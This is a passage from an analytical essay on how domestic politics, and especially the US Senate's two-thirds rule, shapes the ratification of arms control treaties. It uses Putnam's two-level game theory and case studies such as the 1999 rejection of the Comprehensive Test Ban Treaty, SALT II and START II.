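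| Votes required | Pivotal senator before polarisation | Treaties that pass | Pivotal senator after polarisation | Treaties that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 6.4 | Above 0.8 | 7.4 | Above 2.8 |
| 67 | 8.0 | Above 4.0 | 9.0 | Above 6.0 |

When the pivotal senator moves one point, the edge of the win-set moves two. To win over a senator at 9.0, negotiators would have to bring the treaty to just above 6, because a treaty at 6 is as far from 9 as the no-treaty outcome at 12. If the foreign government will accept nothing above 5.5, polarisation has made a treaty impossible. Under a simple majority rule, any treaty between 2.8 and 5.5 would still be possible.

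The positions are invented, and real senators do not vote on treaties by ideology alone. Some trade their vote for something else they want, and some follow a president of their own party. But polarisation can do more harm than the example shows. If party leaders punish senators who help the other party's president, a senator at 8.0 may vote against a treaty even if he or she prefers it to no treaty.

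Putnam argues that party discipline enlarges the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, when it holds the governing party together, because the leader can count on the party's support for more deals. This fits a British government with a majority in the Commons. But discipline in the opposition makes ratification harder for an American president who needs votes from both parties.

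### When a tight constraint wins better terms

A small win-set can also be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to concede. A president who says the Senate would never accept a proposal may get a better one. Later writers call this the *Schelling conjecture*.

The invented Senate shows how a constraint at home can strengthen a negotiating position, and when it prevents a deal. Before polarisation, a simple majority rule would have let the president sign anything between 0.8 and the foreign government's limit of 5.5. The two-thirds rule leaves only the range from 4.0 to 5.5, so the foreign government has to accept terms closer to what American sceptics want. After polarisation, the Senate wants more than the foreign government can give, and the talks deadlock. Schelling warned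 of this risk, and Putnam describes the same sequence, in which one side gains from a smaller win-set until the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap.

American negotiators used the tactic during the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s. The secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously threaten approval. The European Union may benefit similarly in trade talks. Meunier and her co-authors attribute its frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power its negotiators gain from its unusual institutions.

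Formal models support the conjecture only under certain conditions. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) analysed a negotiation in which both sides need approval at home. Tarar found that a tightly constrained negotiator does better than if neither side were constrained, provided the other side's constraint is low or medium. But Tarar also found that when the negotiators have incomplete information, the result can be the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

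The effect of a domestic veto also depends on who holds it. In *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, Mo finds that a negotiator will not give someone at home a veto if the foreign side is unsure what the negotiator wants and the person at home wants something too different. Presidents did not choose the Senate's veto, and they may prefer not to have it when a third of the Senate sharply disagrees with them. Macartan Humphreys finds that negotiators gain from disagreement at home on matters where the two negotiators disagree, but from unity at home on matters where they agree. A Senate fight over how many missiles each side keeps could therefore help a president bargain, while a fight over whether to have limits at all would probably hurt.

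Negotiators who cite domestic constraints may win terms that the pivotal senator prefers, but those terms are not always better arms control. If that senator wants to protect an American weapons programme, the concession may be a looser limit for both sides. Some governments can also use this tactic more effectively than others. Putnam points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have trouble convincing anyone that domestic pressure limits what they can accept, presumably even when it does.

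### Organised opponents, delay and elections

The arithmetic so far treats every senator's view as fixed and equally strong. But the people who would lose most from an agreement tend to work hardest to influence the decision. An arms treaty might close a production line, end a research programme or expose a company's plants to inspection, and those affected know who they are. The benefit, a somewhat lower risk of war, is spread across the whole population, and nobody can identify a war that the treaty prevented. Putnam uses this logic to explain why domestic politics matters more in trade talks than in monetary ones, where more people stay out of the argument. He also argues that diplomats value secrecy partly because publicity often brings in people who worry less about the talks failing. Secrecy is of limited use for a treaty that must eventually go before the Senate.

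Putnam doesn't test the idea on arms control. Organised groups also don't always stand to lose from a treaty, and a firm may prefer one that imposes the same rules on its foreign competitors. Still, groups that face a definite loss have an advantage over a public that expects an uncertain gain, particularly when they can block the treaty without anyone voting against it.

Opponents can often defeat a treaty just by delaying it. Supporters have to get it through the committee, find floor time and assemble 67 votes, and opponents need to prevent only one of these. Delay also spares opponents from having to defend a vote against a popular treaty.

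The best-known statistical study of such delays, *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013), examined a different kind of agreement, bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Governments have signed thousands of these, many with similar terms, so comparing how long they take to ratify is a fairly good way to look for the influence of domestic politics. The study found that the time between signature and ratification was longer when governments faced stronger political constraints at home. This is compatible with Gutmann and Kiesow Cortez's finding that the number of veto players made no discernible difference to how many agreements democracies concluded, since constraints may slow approval more often than they prevent it.

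This result may not carry over to arms control. Most investment treaties attract little public attention, so a long wait may come from a crowded calendar or a slow ministry rather than from opponents. Delay also matters more when the other party can keep building weapons in the meantime. That gives supporters of an arms treaty more reason to hurry, but it also lets opponents cite the adversary's actions during the delay as grounds for rejection. The result is also an average over many countries, like Gutmann and Kiesow Cortez's. The study makes it more plausible that constraints at home cause delay, but it doesn't show how much delay to expect in the Senate.

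Delay is most damaging when it runs past an election. About a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years, so if a treaty waits four years, about two-thirds of the seats will have been up for election since it was signed. There may also be a new president, who may never press for a vote.

Elections can undo an agreement even where no legislature has to approve it. In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) argue that formal ratification is rare and that leaders mostly worry about how an agreement will look to voters. In their model, a foreign power offers a deal to a country's leader, the country holds an election, and the winner can try to renegotiate. A new leader can credibly demand new terms only if they would rather have no deal than keep the inherited one.

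In their numerical example, cooperation is worth 1/2 to one party's leader and 1/4 to the other's, and a concession of size *x* costs either of them *x*². A concession of 1/3 costs 1/9, so both leaders gain from the deal. A concession of 2/3 costs 4/9, so the first leader still gains but the second would rather walk away. A foreign government that presses the first leader for the larger concession gets better terms today, but they may not survive if the other party wins the next election. By this reasoning, a more modest agreement that both parties can accept is worth more than it appears at signing.

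The 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows how a change of government in either country can endanger an agreement. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and took the United States out of it in May 2018. In 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who insisted on more sanctions relief in exchange for reviving it. Melnick and Smith think the American withdrawal helped Iran's hardliners win. If so, a change of government in one country narrowed the terms the other could accept.

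The model also weakens the Schelling conjecture. When voters judge candidates by what each would do with the agreement after the election, the leader who is less willing to concede may turn down a deal that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases may accept worse terms than a more willing leader would. Melnick and Smith conclude that the bargaining advantage of a constraint depends on how voters decide. They treat the foreign power as a single actor without elections, which leaves out the kind of interaction in their Iranian example.

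### What negotiators anticipate

Negotiators can anticipate ratification votes, which makes the historical record harder to interpret. As Putnam notes, if they knew exactly which agreements each side would ratify, they would never submit one that was going to fail. Every treaty they submitted would then pass, however demanding the approval rule was.

Suppose a president could negotiate ten treaties and the Senate would approve only four of them. If he predicts the Senate's votes perfectly, he signs those four and all of them pass. If he wrongly expects the Senate to approve a fifth, he signs five and one fails. The failure rate rises from zero to 20%, even though the Senate's opposition prevents six treaties in both cases. A low failure rate can therefore mean either that the Senate is easy to satisfy or that presidents rarely attempt treaties it would reject.

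Some failures of ratification will therefore appear in the record as talks that collapsed or never began. Putnam gives the example of secret negotiations between the United States and Iran in the 1980s to exchange arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them, without a vote in either country. Other failures will appear as weak treaties, because negotiators dropped whatever would have lost them votes. This would help explain Brender's finding that states ratify more readily when compliance is less of a burden.

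Because negotiators anticipate rejection at home, counts of rejected treaties probably understate the influence of domestic politics. But Coe and Vaynman's monitoring problem would also cause some talks to fail or never start, and a list of such talks cannot separate the two explanations. Records of what negotiators said at the time might separate them. Approval was the obstacle if officials dropped a provision because they could not find 67 Senate votes for it, and monitoring was the obstacle if they dropped it because their own military would not let inspectors in. Putnam, however, would count the military among the domestic groups whose approval a leader needs.

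The record can also make legislatures look more opposed to treaties than they were, because some treaties that failed after signature could have been approved. A leader may sign a treaty to gain popularity from a summit, with no intention of fighting for its approval. Or a leader may refuse the terms on which a legislature would approve it. In 1919, President Wilson rejected certain reservations to the Treaty of Versailles, although Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the Senate would have approved the treaty with them and that Britain and France would have accepted them.

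### How change at home can help

Foreign negotiations can also strengthen people at home who already want what the other side is asking for. Putnam built his theory around one such success, the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to stimulate the German economy, which some of his officials had favored but could not get past the finance ministry and the central bank. President Carter promised to end controls on domestic oil prices, which Congress had resisted. Each leader used the other's demands to win an argument at home, and the governments carried out nearly everything they had promised. The same could happen in arms control if some people in a government wanted to cut a weapons program for their own reasons, perhaps to save money. But the stronger the rivalry between the countries, the more easily domestic opponents can accuse these people of doing the adversary's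 work.

Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), goes further and argues that political upheaval can make arms control possible. She assembled data on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. In her account, the main factor is how sure a state is about whether its adversary would comply. New leaders, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest in the adversary's country make the state less sure of its earlier judgment, which can lead to an agreement in two ways.

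States that trust each other to show restraint may not need a written agreement. When upheaval in one makes the other less confident, they have a reason to put their understanding in writing and add light reporting. Vaynman calls this *hedging*. States that expect each other to cheat usually sign nothing. If upheaval raises the possibility that the adversary has changed, an agreement may become worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring in case it has not. She calls this *risking*.

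A state can have good reason to risk an agreement even when it has little trust in its adversary. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state gains 10 from a monitored agreement if the adversary complies and loses 5 if the adversary cheats. Without monitoring, it would lose 30 from cheating because it would not have inspectors to give early warning. If the state puts the chance of cheating at 90%, it expects to lose 3.5 from the monitored agreement, so it stays out. If a change of leadership lowers its estimate to 60%, it expects to gain 1, so it signs even though it still thinks cheating is more likely than not. At that same estimate, it would expect to lose 14 from an agreement without monitoring.

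Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in a Miami hotel room over how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Memos show that Gorbachev's senior advisers in Moscow had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 midterm elections. The two governments signed the treaty that December. The evidence is weaker for the Soviet side. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce, and infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Reagan's troubles had made the United States more serious about arms limits.

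Her argument is compatible with the claim that elections endanger treaties, because it concerns an earlier stage. She asks when rivals will reach an agreement, and the upheaval that matters then is what each sees in the other. Ratification is endangered by changes in a state's own government after it has signed. A new leadership in Moscow might persuade Washington to try for a treaty, and a new president in Washington might then leave it pending in the Senate. Turmoil in one country can both make its government look newly open to a deal and remove the people who signed the deal before the legislature votes.

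## Treaties stopped or delayed in the United States Senate

For most of the twentieth century, the Senate stopped arms control treaties by not voting on them. Bunn and Rhinelander (1999), in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, point out that the Senate rejected no treaty on international security between the Treaty of Versailles and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. When a treaty lacked the votes, senators postponed the vote, in one case for about fifty years. The test ban treaty was also headed for postponement until both parties, for opposite reasons, wanted a vote.

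### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The treaty permanently bans nuclear explosions of any size. It provides for a network of 321 stations to detect secret tests, and members can request inspections of suspicious sites. The United States had stopped testing in 1992. It planned to keep its existing warheads reliable through "stockpile stewardship", a programme of computer simulations, laboratory experiments and component checks that cost $4.5 billion a year.

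President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told him that the committee would hold no hearings on it until the administration submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of amendments to the ABM Treaty. Conservative senators hoped to defeat both. Clinton's advisers planned to submit the ABM amendments after Russia ratified START II, but the Russian parliament did not act, so the test ban treaty stayed in committee.

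Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups supporting the treaty, argues in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that the administration should have used this time to win over undecided senators. The administration gave priority to other matters, including the expansion of NATO. In the first half of 1999, Clinton's impeachment trial and the war over Kosovo left little room for anything else.

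Clinton later said that opponents had refused for two years to hold a single hearing. That was true of Helms's committee, but a subcommittee of the Governmental Affairs Committee held hearings in October 1997 and March 1998. According to a U.S. Senate transcript, John Holum, the head of the government's arms control agency, told the subcommittee that the treaty would all but rule out another arms race like that of the Cold War. The subcommittee had no power to send the treaty to the full Senate.

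#### How the vote came about

On 20 July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings on the treaty, and Helms refused. In September Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until its leaders scheduled a debate. Polls showed that at least 70% of the public favoured the treaty, and Democrats hoped this would pressure Republicans.

They did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had spent months privately collecting votes against it. His group avoided colleagues who might reveal the effort. It arranged for former officials, notably James Schlesinger, secretary of defence under Presidents Nixon and Ford, to brief undecided Republicans. By Kyl's account, he had 34 votes by 14 September, enough to block the treaty, and 42 by the end of the month.

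With those votes, the Republicans no longer needed to keep the treaty in committee. On 30 September Majority Leader Trent Lott offered the Democrats a vote within a week, after ten hours of debate. They bargained for more time and on 1 October agreed to a vote as early as 12 October, after up to 22 hours of debate, with one amendment allowed from each party's leader. This schedule made it almost impossible for the administration to repeat what it had done for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, when it won over sceptical Republicans by negotiating a long list of conditions.

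White House staff had wanted the Democrats to turn the offer down, because they thought two weeks was too short to change Republican minds. But the Democrats had demanded a vote so publicly that refusing one would have looked foolish. Many thought a treaty stuck in committee had almost no chance of ratification, and some expected to win a majority, if not two-thirds, and to use the issue in the 2000 election.

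Clinton began to campaign hard for the treaty only after the Senate had set a date for a vote. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes three days of hearings in which testimony from the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories hurt the treaty's supporters most. On 7 October the directors told the Armed Services Committee that nobody could guarantee the stewardship programme would work. The next day they issued a joint statement saying they were confident that, with full support, the programme would maintain the deterrent without testing. By the end of that day, several Republicans whose votes the treaty needed had announced that they would oppose it.

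#### The attempt to postpone

Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, started discussing a delay as early as 5 October, when it was clear that the treaty would lose. Lott insisted that Clinton ask for the delay and promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, Republicans feared that without the promise he would use the postponement against them in the 2000 election. Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise, which he thought would limit his options in a diplomatic emergency. Daschle then pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed.

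The Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so changing the date required the consent of all 100 senators. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay. Kyl, Helms and a few others, including Bob Smith of New Hampshire, refused. Smith told the Senate that postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty.

The Senate had interrupted the treaty debate to deal with a farm spending bill, and it needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. The Congressional Record (1999) shows that the motion to return passed 55 to 45. If five Republicans had joined the 45 Democrats in voting no, the motion would have failed and the treaty would have stayed on the calendar undecided. No Republican did, not even the 24 who had asked for a delay or the four who would vote for the treaty itself. Lott, their leader, had made the motion, and they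 were not willing to defeat him on a question of scheduling.

Later that day, 13 October, the Senate rejected the treaty. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists 48 senators in favour and 51 against, which left the treaty 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Robert Byrd, a Democrat who objected to the rushed procedure, answered "present".

#### After the vote

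Helms had argued that the Senate must reject the treaty, because a pending treaty would keep binding the United States as a signatory. Daschle replied that only the president could end that obligation. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took the same position within a week of the vote, when she wrote to foreign governments that the United States would continue to act as a signatory. Lott said the vote had released the United States from that obligation. Established practice supported Albright, so the rejection probably did not achieve the legal result Helms wanted.

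The Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not lead to new American nuclear tests. International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) reports that Republicans who had voted no still wanted the United States to keep its moratorium. President George W. Bush opposed ratification but did not resume testing. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee when the Congress that rejected it ended, and the Senate has not voted on it since.

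### Party loyalty and doubts about the test ban

Clinton blamed partisanship for the Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, replied that opponents had never appealed to party loyalty and that senators had rejected a bad treaty. He was right that the treaty's critics had a serious case, though some of their arguments were stronger than others.

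#### The critics' case

Opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) worried mainly that warheads would deteriorate without anyone knowing. Kyl (2000), in *Senator Kyl Outlines Opposition to CTBT Ratification*, said that about a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment. In three-quarters of those cases, he said, only testing had revealed the problem. The arsenal was down to nine types of warhead, so a fault in one type could affect a large part of it.

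In response, Kimball's Arms Control Association article cites a 1996 study by the three laboratories of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests uncovered fewer than 1% of them, and inspectors found the rest by taking weapons apart and checking the components. Of 387 tests since 1970, only one had detected a flaw caused by age.

Both sets of figures could be right, because Kyl counted designs and the laboratories counted defects. A few defects found by testing could have affected many designs. But nearly all the tests that uncovered defects involved weapons that had entered service before 1970 and had since been retired, so the history Kyl cited was a poor guide to the arsenal of 1999.

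The critics also doubted that anyone could verify the ban. Their most persuasive spokesman was Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had fought for the INF Treaty, both START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, Lugar (1999) said that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons, and that a state could muffle a larger one in a suitable cavern. An inspection would need 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member executive council, whereas an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. A country could also put 50 square kilometres off limits to inspectors.

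Kimball, who supported the treaty, argued that the tests the monitoring system missed would be too small to matter, because an explosion below a few hundred tons does not show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon works. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, disagreed. He told senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if other countries tested just below the limit of detection while it did not test at all.

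The Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 did nothing to stop other countries from testing in secret, which they could already do. Defence Secretary William Cohen testified that ratification would improve detection by adding several hundred monitoring sites. In return, the United States would have given up its freedom to test, which it was not using. The value of that freedom depended mostly on whether the stewardship programme could maintain the arsenal without testing, and in 1999 the laboratories expected to need at least another decade to find out.

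The claim that the treaty would do little against the spread of nuclear weapons was only partly convincing. Kyl quoted CIA director George Tenet, who had testified that a country could build a simple bomb without testing it. But in the same testimony, Tenet said that testing becomes critical when a country moves to more advanced designs. That point supports the treaty's defenders, who wanted to hold back the development of new warheads in countries that already had simpler ones.

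Supporters had more trouble with enforcement. Lugar noted that any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. Kyl pointed to Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s although the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited it. The Security Council had responded by asking both sides for restraint in a mild resolution.

Some critics would have preferred a temporary ban. Owens (1999), in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*, compared the treaty to the ABM Treaty, which still limited American missile defences although the Soviet Union no longer existed. American negotiators had at first sought the option to withdraw after ten years and permission for very small tests, but other governments strongly opposed both. In Putnam's terms, the foreign win-set and the Senate's may not have overlapped, because a ban loose enough for Lugar might have been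 unacceptable to the countries that had to sign it.

#### What party loyalty explains

The technical arguments do not explain why the vote split along party lines. All senators had access to the same hearings and experts, yet 44 of 45 Democrats voted for the treaty and only four Republicans did. Neither party had waited for the evidence. Kyl had enough votes to block the treaty before the October hearings began, and he observed that almost all the Democrats had declared their support at the start of the debate.

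In 1997, Bunn and Rhinelander predicted that the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty until after the 2000 election. They said they knew of only one important security treaty negotiated under a Democratic president since the 1940s that the Senate had approved, the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere. That overstates the pattern, since the Senate approved NATO's enlargement under Clinton in 1998 and New START under Obama in 2010. But a Democratic president facing a Republican Senate did start at a disadvantage.

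Kyl's defence of the procedure is weaker than his case against the treaty. He said that the Senate had spent more hours debating the test ban than the START I, START II and European conventional forces treaties combined. Helms's figures in the Congressional Record were 9½ hours for START I and 6 each for the other two, or 21½ in total, compared with 22 for the test ban. But the 22 hours were those scheduled, and Lott estimated on the day of the vote that the debate would take 15 or 16. The Foreign Relations Committee had also held only one day of hearings on the test ban, compared with 19 on START I and 23 on the INF Treaty.

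The treaty lost some support because the vote was rushed. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and two other former officials asked for a postponement so that the sides could clarify the disputed points. When that failed, Kissinger wrote to Helms on the day of the vote that he could not recommend approval. Lugar regretted the "abrupt and truncated" process and said that many senators knew little about the treaty. John McCain would have preferred to wait but voted no.

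Even with more time, the treaty would probably have failed. With Byrd, its supporters would have had 49 votes, and they needed another 18 from Republicans. The obvious candidates were the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter asking for a delay. Democrats would have had to persuade 18 of the 24 if none of the treaty's four Republican supporters had signed, or 18 of the other 20 if all four had. Some of the signers were firm opponents who only wanted to spare the United States the embarrassment of a public defeat.

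Doubts about the treaty therefore explain much of why it fell short of a two-thirds majority in 1999, though party loyalty made those doubts more common among Republicans. Partisanship better explains why the Senate voted at all. A clear majority of senators wanted to leave the treaty pending, but 24 Republicans among them supported their leader instead.

### SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250. Democrats controlled the Senate, but one of them, Henry Jackson of Washington, was among the treaty's strongest opponents. Critics objected that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its largest missiles, which the United States could not match, and they doubted that American intelligence could check compliance with some of the limits. The continuing growth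 of Soviet forces made the treaty look even less valuable. In November the Foreign Relations Committee sent it to the floor by 9 votes to 6, short of the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate's consideration. Woolf judges that support for the treaty was probably too weak even before the invasion, which is often blamed for its failure. The invasion made the vote hopeless and gave Carter a reason to avoid it.

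The United States and the Soviet Union kept observing SALT II's main limits. Carter cited a signatory's legal duty in the period before ratification. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he pledged not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. He presented this as a policy, which he could change at any time. In 1985 he retired an old missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a limit.

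Woolf says the policy lasted until 1985, when the treaty would have expired. But the United States under Reagan stayed within the limits until November 1986, when it exceeded one by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

The treaty was easier to follow because the two sides could do most of the counting by satellite. Neither had to admit inspectors, which a government is unlikely to do for a treaty that does not bind it. But the unratified treaty worked better at limiting the growth of arsenals than at reducing them. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 missiles and bombers when it signed and would have had to scrap about 250 of them. It did not make those cuts because the treaty never entered into force.

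The two governments never reopened SALT II. They began separate talks in the 1980s, in which the United States had different goals, and signed START in 1991, after the Soviet leadership had changed. Senators who hoped that blocking SALT II would soon produce a better treaty waited twelve years for START.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, is the only treaty that delay clearly improved. President Ford sent it to the Senate in 1976 with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, and it stalled there over how to measure Soviet tests.

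Geology made the size of Soviet tests difficult to estimate. Analysts estimate the size of an underground explosion from the magnitude of its seismic waves, but the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. The rock under the main Soviet test site transmitted waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the United States had calibrated its methods.

A small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimate of explosive power. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power, and that Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the reading. An analyst who ignored the effect of the rock would overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 375. If the analyst corrected too much for the rock, an illegal test could look legal.

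The Senate did not vote on the treaty, and President Carter tried to negotiate a complete ban. Both governments had pledged to respect the limit, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. The dispute was hard to settle with seismic data alone.

When talks resumed in 1987, the two sides agreed to measure some explosions on site. The American method used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the wave's speed showed how powerful the explosion was. In 1988 each side tried out its equipment at the other's test site. The protocols they signed in 1990 allowed such measurements for tests with a planned size above 50 kilotons. The Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0.

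The senators who asked for better monitoring in the 1970s were right that they could get it, but circumstances helped them. The delay did little harm, since both sides said they would keep to the limit in the meantime. The Reagan administration shared the Senate's concerns and demanded better verification itself. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was willing to admit foreign technicians to a nuclear test site, which his predecessors had resisted.

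The change was also easier because only two governments had to agree to it. After the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban in 1999, some commentators proposed renegotiating it to allow small tests and set an end date. Kimball thought this unrealistic because 61 states had negotiated the treaty and 155 had signed it. Woolf found in 2015 that the treaty's members had no plans to reopen the text.

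### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The United States had proposed the ban on gas and signed the protocol that June, but did not ratify it until 1975.

When the Geneva Protocol reached the Senate floor in 1926, the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against it. They argued that gas was no crueller than other weapons and that the country would need it if an enemy used it first. Supporters lacked the two-thirds majority they needed, so the Senate sent the protocol back to committee without a vote. This fits Putnam's account of organised opponents, because the Chemical Warfare Service stood to lose much of its purpose and nobody on the other side had as much at stake.

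The protocol then sat in the Senate for two decades. President Truman withdrew it in 1947 along with other old treaties, and President Nixon sent it back in 1970. By then the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon maintained that the protocol did not cover them, and the Foreign Relations Committee would not proceed with the protocol on that basis. In 1974 President Ford kept this interpretation but gave up the first use of both in war, with a few exceptions. The Senate approved the protocol that December without opposition.

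The treaty's text had not changed in fifty years. A president removed the second obstacle by changing military policy enough to satisfy the Senate, without asking anything of foreign governments. During the long delay, President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that American forces would not use gas first, and they kept to that throughout the Second World War.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Obama administration signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013, although the Senate had already shown that it would not approve it. In March of that year, 53 senators had supported a budget amendment against joining the treaty, and only 34 votes are needed to block ratification. The National Rifle Association and its allies opposed the treaty on gun-rights grounds. The treaty covers international transfers and leaves domestic ownership to each country's own laws, but this did little to reduce the opposition.

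Obama waited until December 2016, a few weeks before he left office, to send the Arms Trade Treaty to the Senate. After President Trump renounced the US signature in 2019, Joe Biden promised during his campaign to return to the treaty. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute that supports the treaty, Biden's administration said it would first review its general policy on arms exports, and it did not finish the review until February 2023. Senior officials from the relevant agencies then confirmed their support for ratification and approved a package to send to the Senate, the center says, but Biden never sent it.

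Officials told advocates informally that other matters had higher priority. They also worried that opponents would link the treaty to Biden's domestic gun control proposals and that it would become an issue in the midterm and presidential elections. These were reasonable grounds for avoiding a vote Biden was almost certain to lose, but they are less convincing as reasons for not writing to the UN Secretary-General to reverse Trump's notice, which required no vote. The Stimson Center thinks Biden could have sent the letter on his first day.

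By December 2024, ten years after the treaty entered into force, it had 116 parties. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, was not one of them. Biden had sent neither the letter nor the treaty, and Trump returned to office the next month.

### What stopped each treaty

| Treaty | Signature to Senate approval | Main obstacle | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 49 years | Organised opposition, then a dispute over tear gas and herbicides | A change in US military policy |
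| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 16 years | Doubts about measuring Soviet tests | New protocols with on-site measurement |
| SALT II | Never approved | Too few votes, then the invasion of Afghanistan | Nothing; START followed in 1991 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Never approved | Technical doubts and a vote that Republican leaders forced | Nothing |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Never approved | Opposition from gun groups, then presidents who disowned or neglected it | Nothing |

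The two-thirds rule mattered most when the Senate did not vote. Supporters of the Geneva Protocol and SALT II expected to fall short of two-thirds, and Biden had little reason to spend time on the Arms Trade Treaty when a third of the Senate could block it. The comprehensive test ban did not win even a simple majority, so requiring only a simple majority would not have saved it in that vote. The requirement for unanimous consent to change the schedule hurt it most directly, because it let a handful of senators force a vote that 62 of their colleagues had asked to postpone.

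## Treaties that needed several ratifications at once

The Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, but the treaty never took effect. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on condition that the United States also approve several later agreements, which the United States never did. A treaty between two countries needs both ratifications, so either legislature can block it or make its approval conditional on a vote in the other. In a treaty among many countries, the drafters can create the same dependence by listing the states that must ratify before anyone is bound. A government that has ratified may then wait decades for the treaty to take effect.

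### START II, 1993 to 2002

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. The treaty would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads by January 2003 and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2000) calls such missiles destabilising because each is an attractive target and a valuable weapon that its owner could easily lose.

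The Senate took three years to approve START II. *Arms Control After START II* (Woolf and Goldman, 2001) attributes part of the delay to President Clinton's quarrel with some members of Congress over reorganising the State Department. Sources differ on the date and count of the vote. NTI's *START II* gives a count of 84 to 7 and, in its summary, a date of September 1996, but the roll call in Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619* shows 87 to 4 on 26 January. That same day, the office of Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, announced in *Senate Gives Approval to START II Treaty with Conditions* (1996) that missile defence remained the top priority. Russia, however, wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, which barred nationwide missile defences.

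Yeltsin submitted START II to the Duma, Russia's lower house, in 1995. Many deputies thought it favoured the United States, and the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes serious objections. Land-based missiles with multiple warheads were the core of Russia's nuclear force, while the United States relied mainly on submarines, whose missiles could still carry several warheads each. The treaty also let each side keep some land-based missiles by removing up to four warheads from each. Most American missiles carried three, so removing two made them legal. Most Russian ones carried ten, and removing four left six, so Russia would have to destroy them. It would then need hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to stay level with the United States, which it could not afford.

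Yeltsin's ministers replied that Russia's missiles were wearing out anyway. Without START II, the United States could keep the 6,000 or so warheads that the previous treaty, START I, allowed, while Russia's total fell. This argument for ratifying was good and became stronger every year, but the Duma held hearings from 1995 to 1997 without scheduling a vote.

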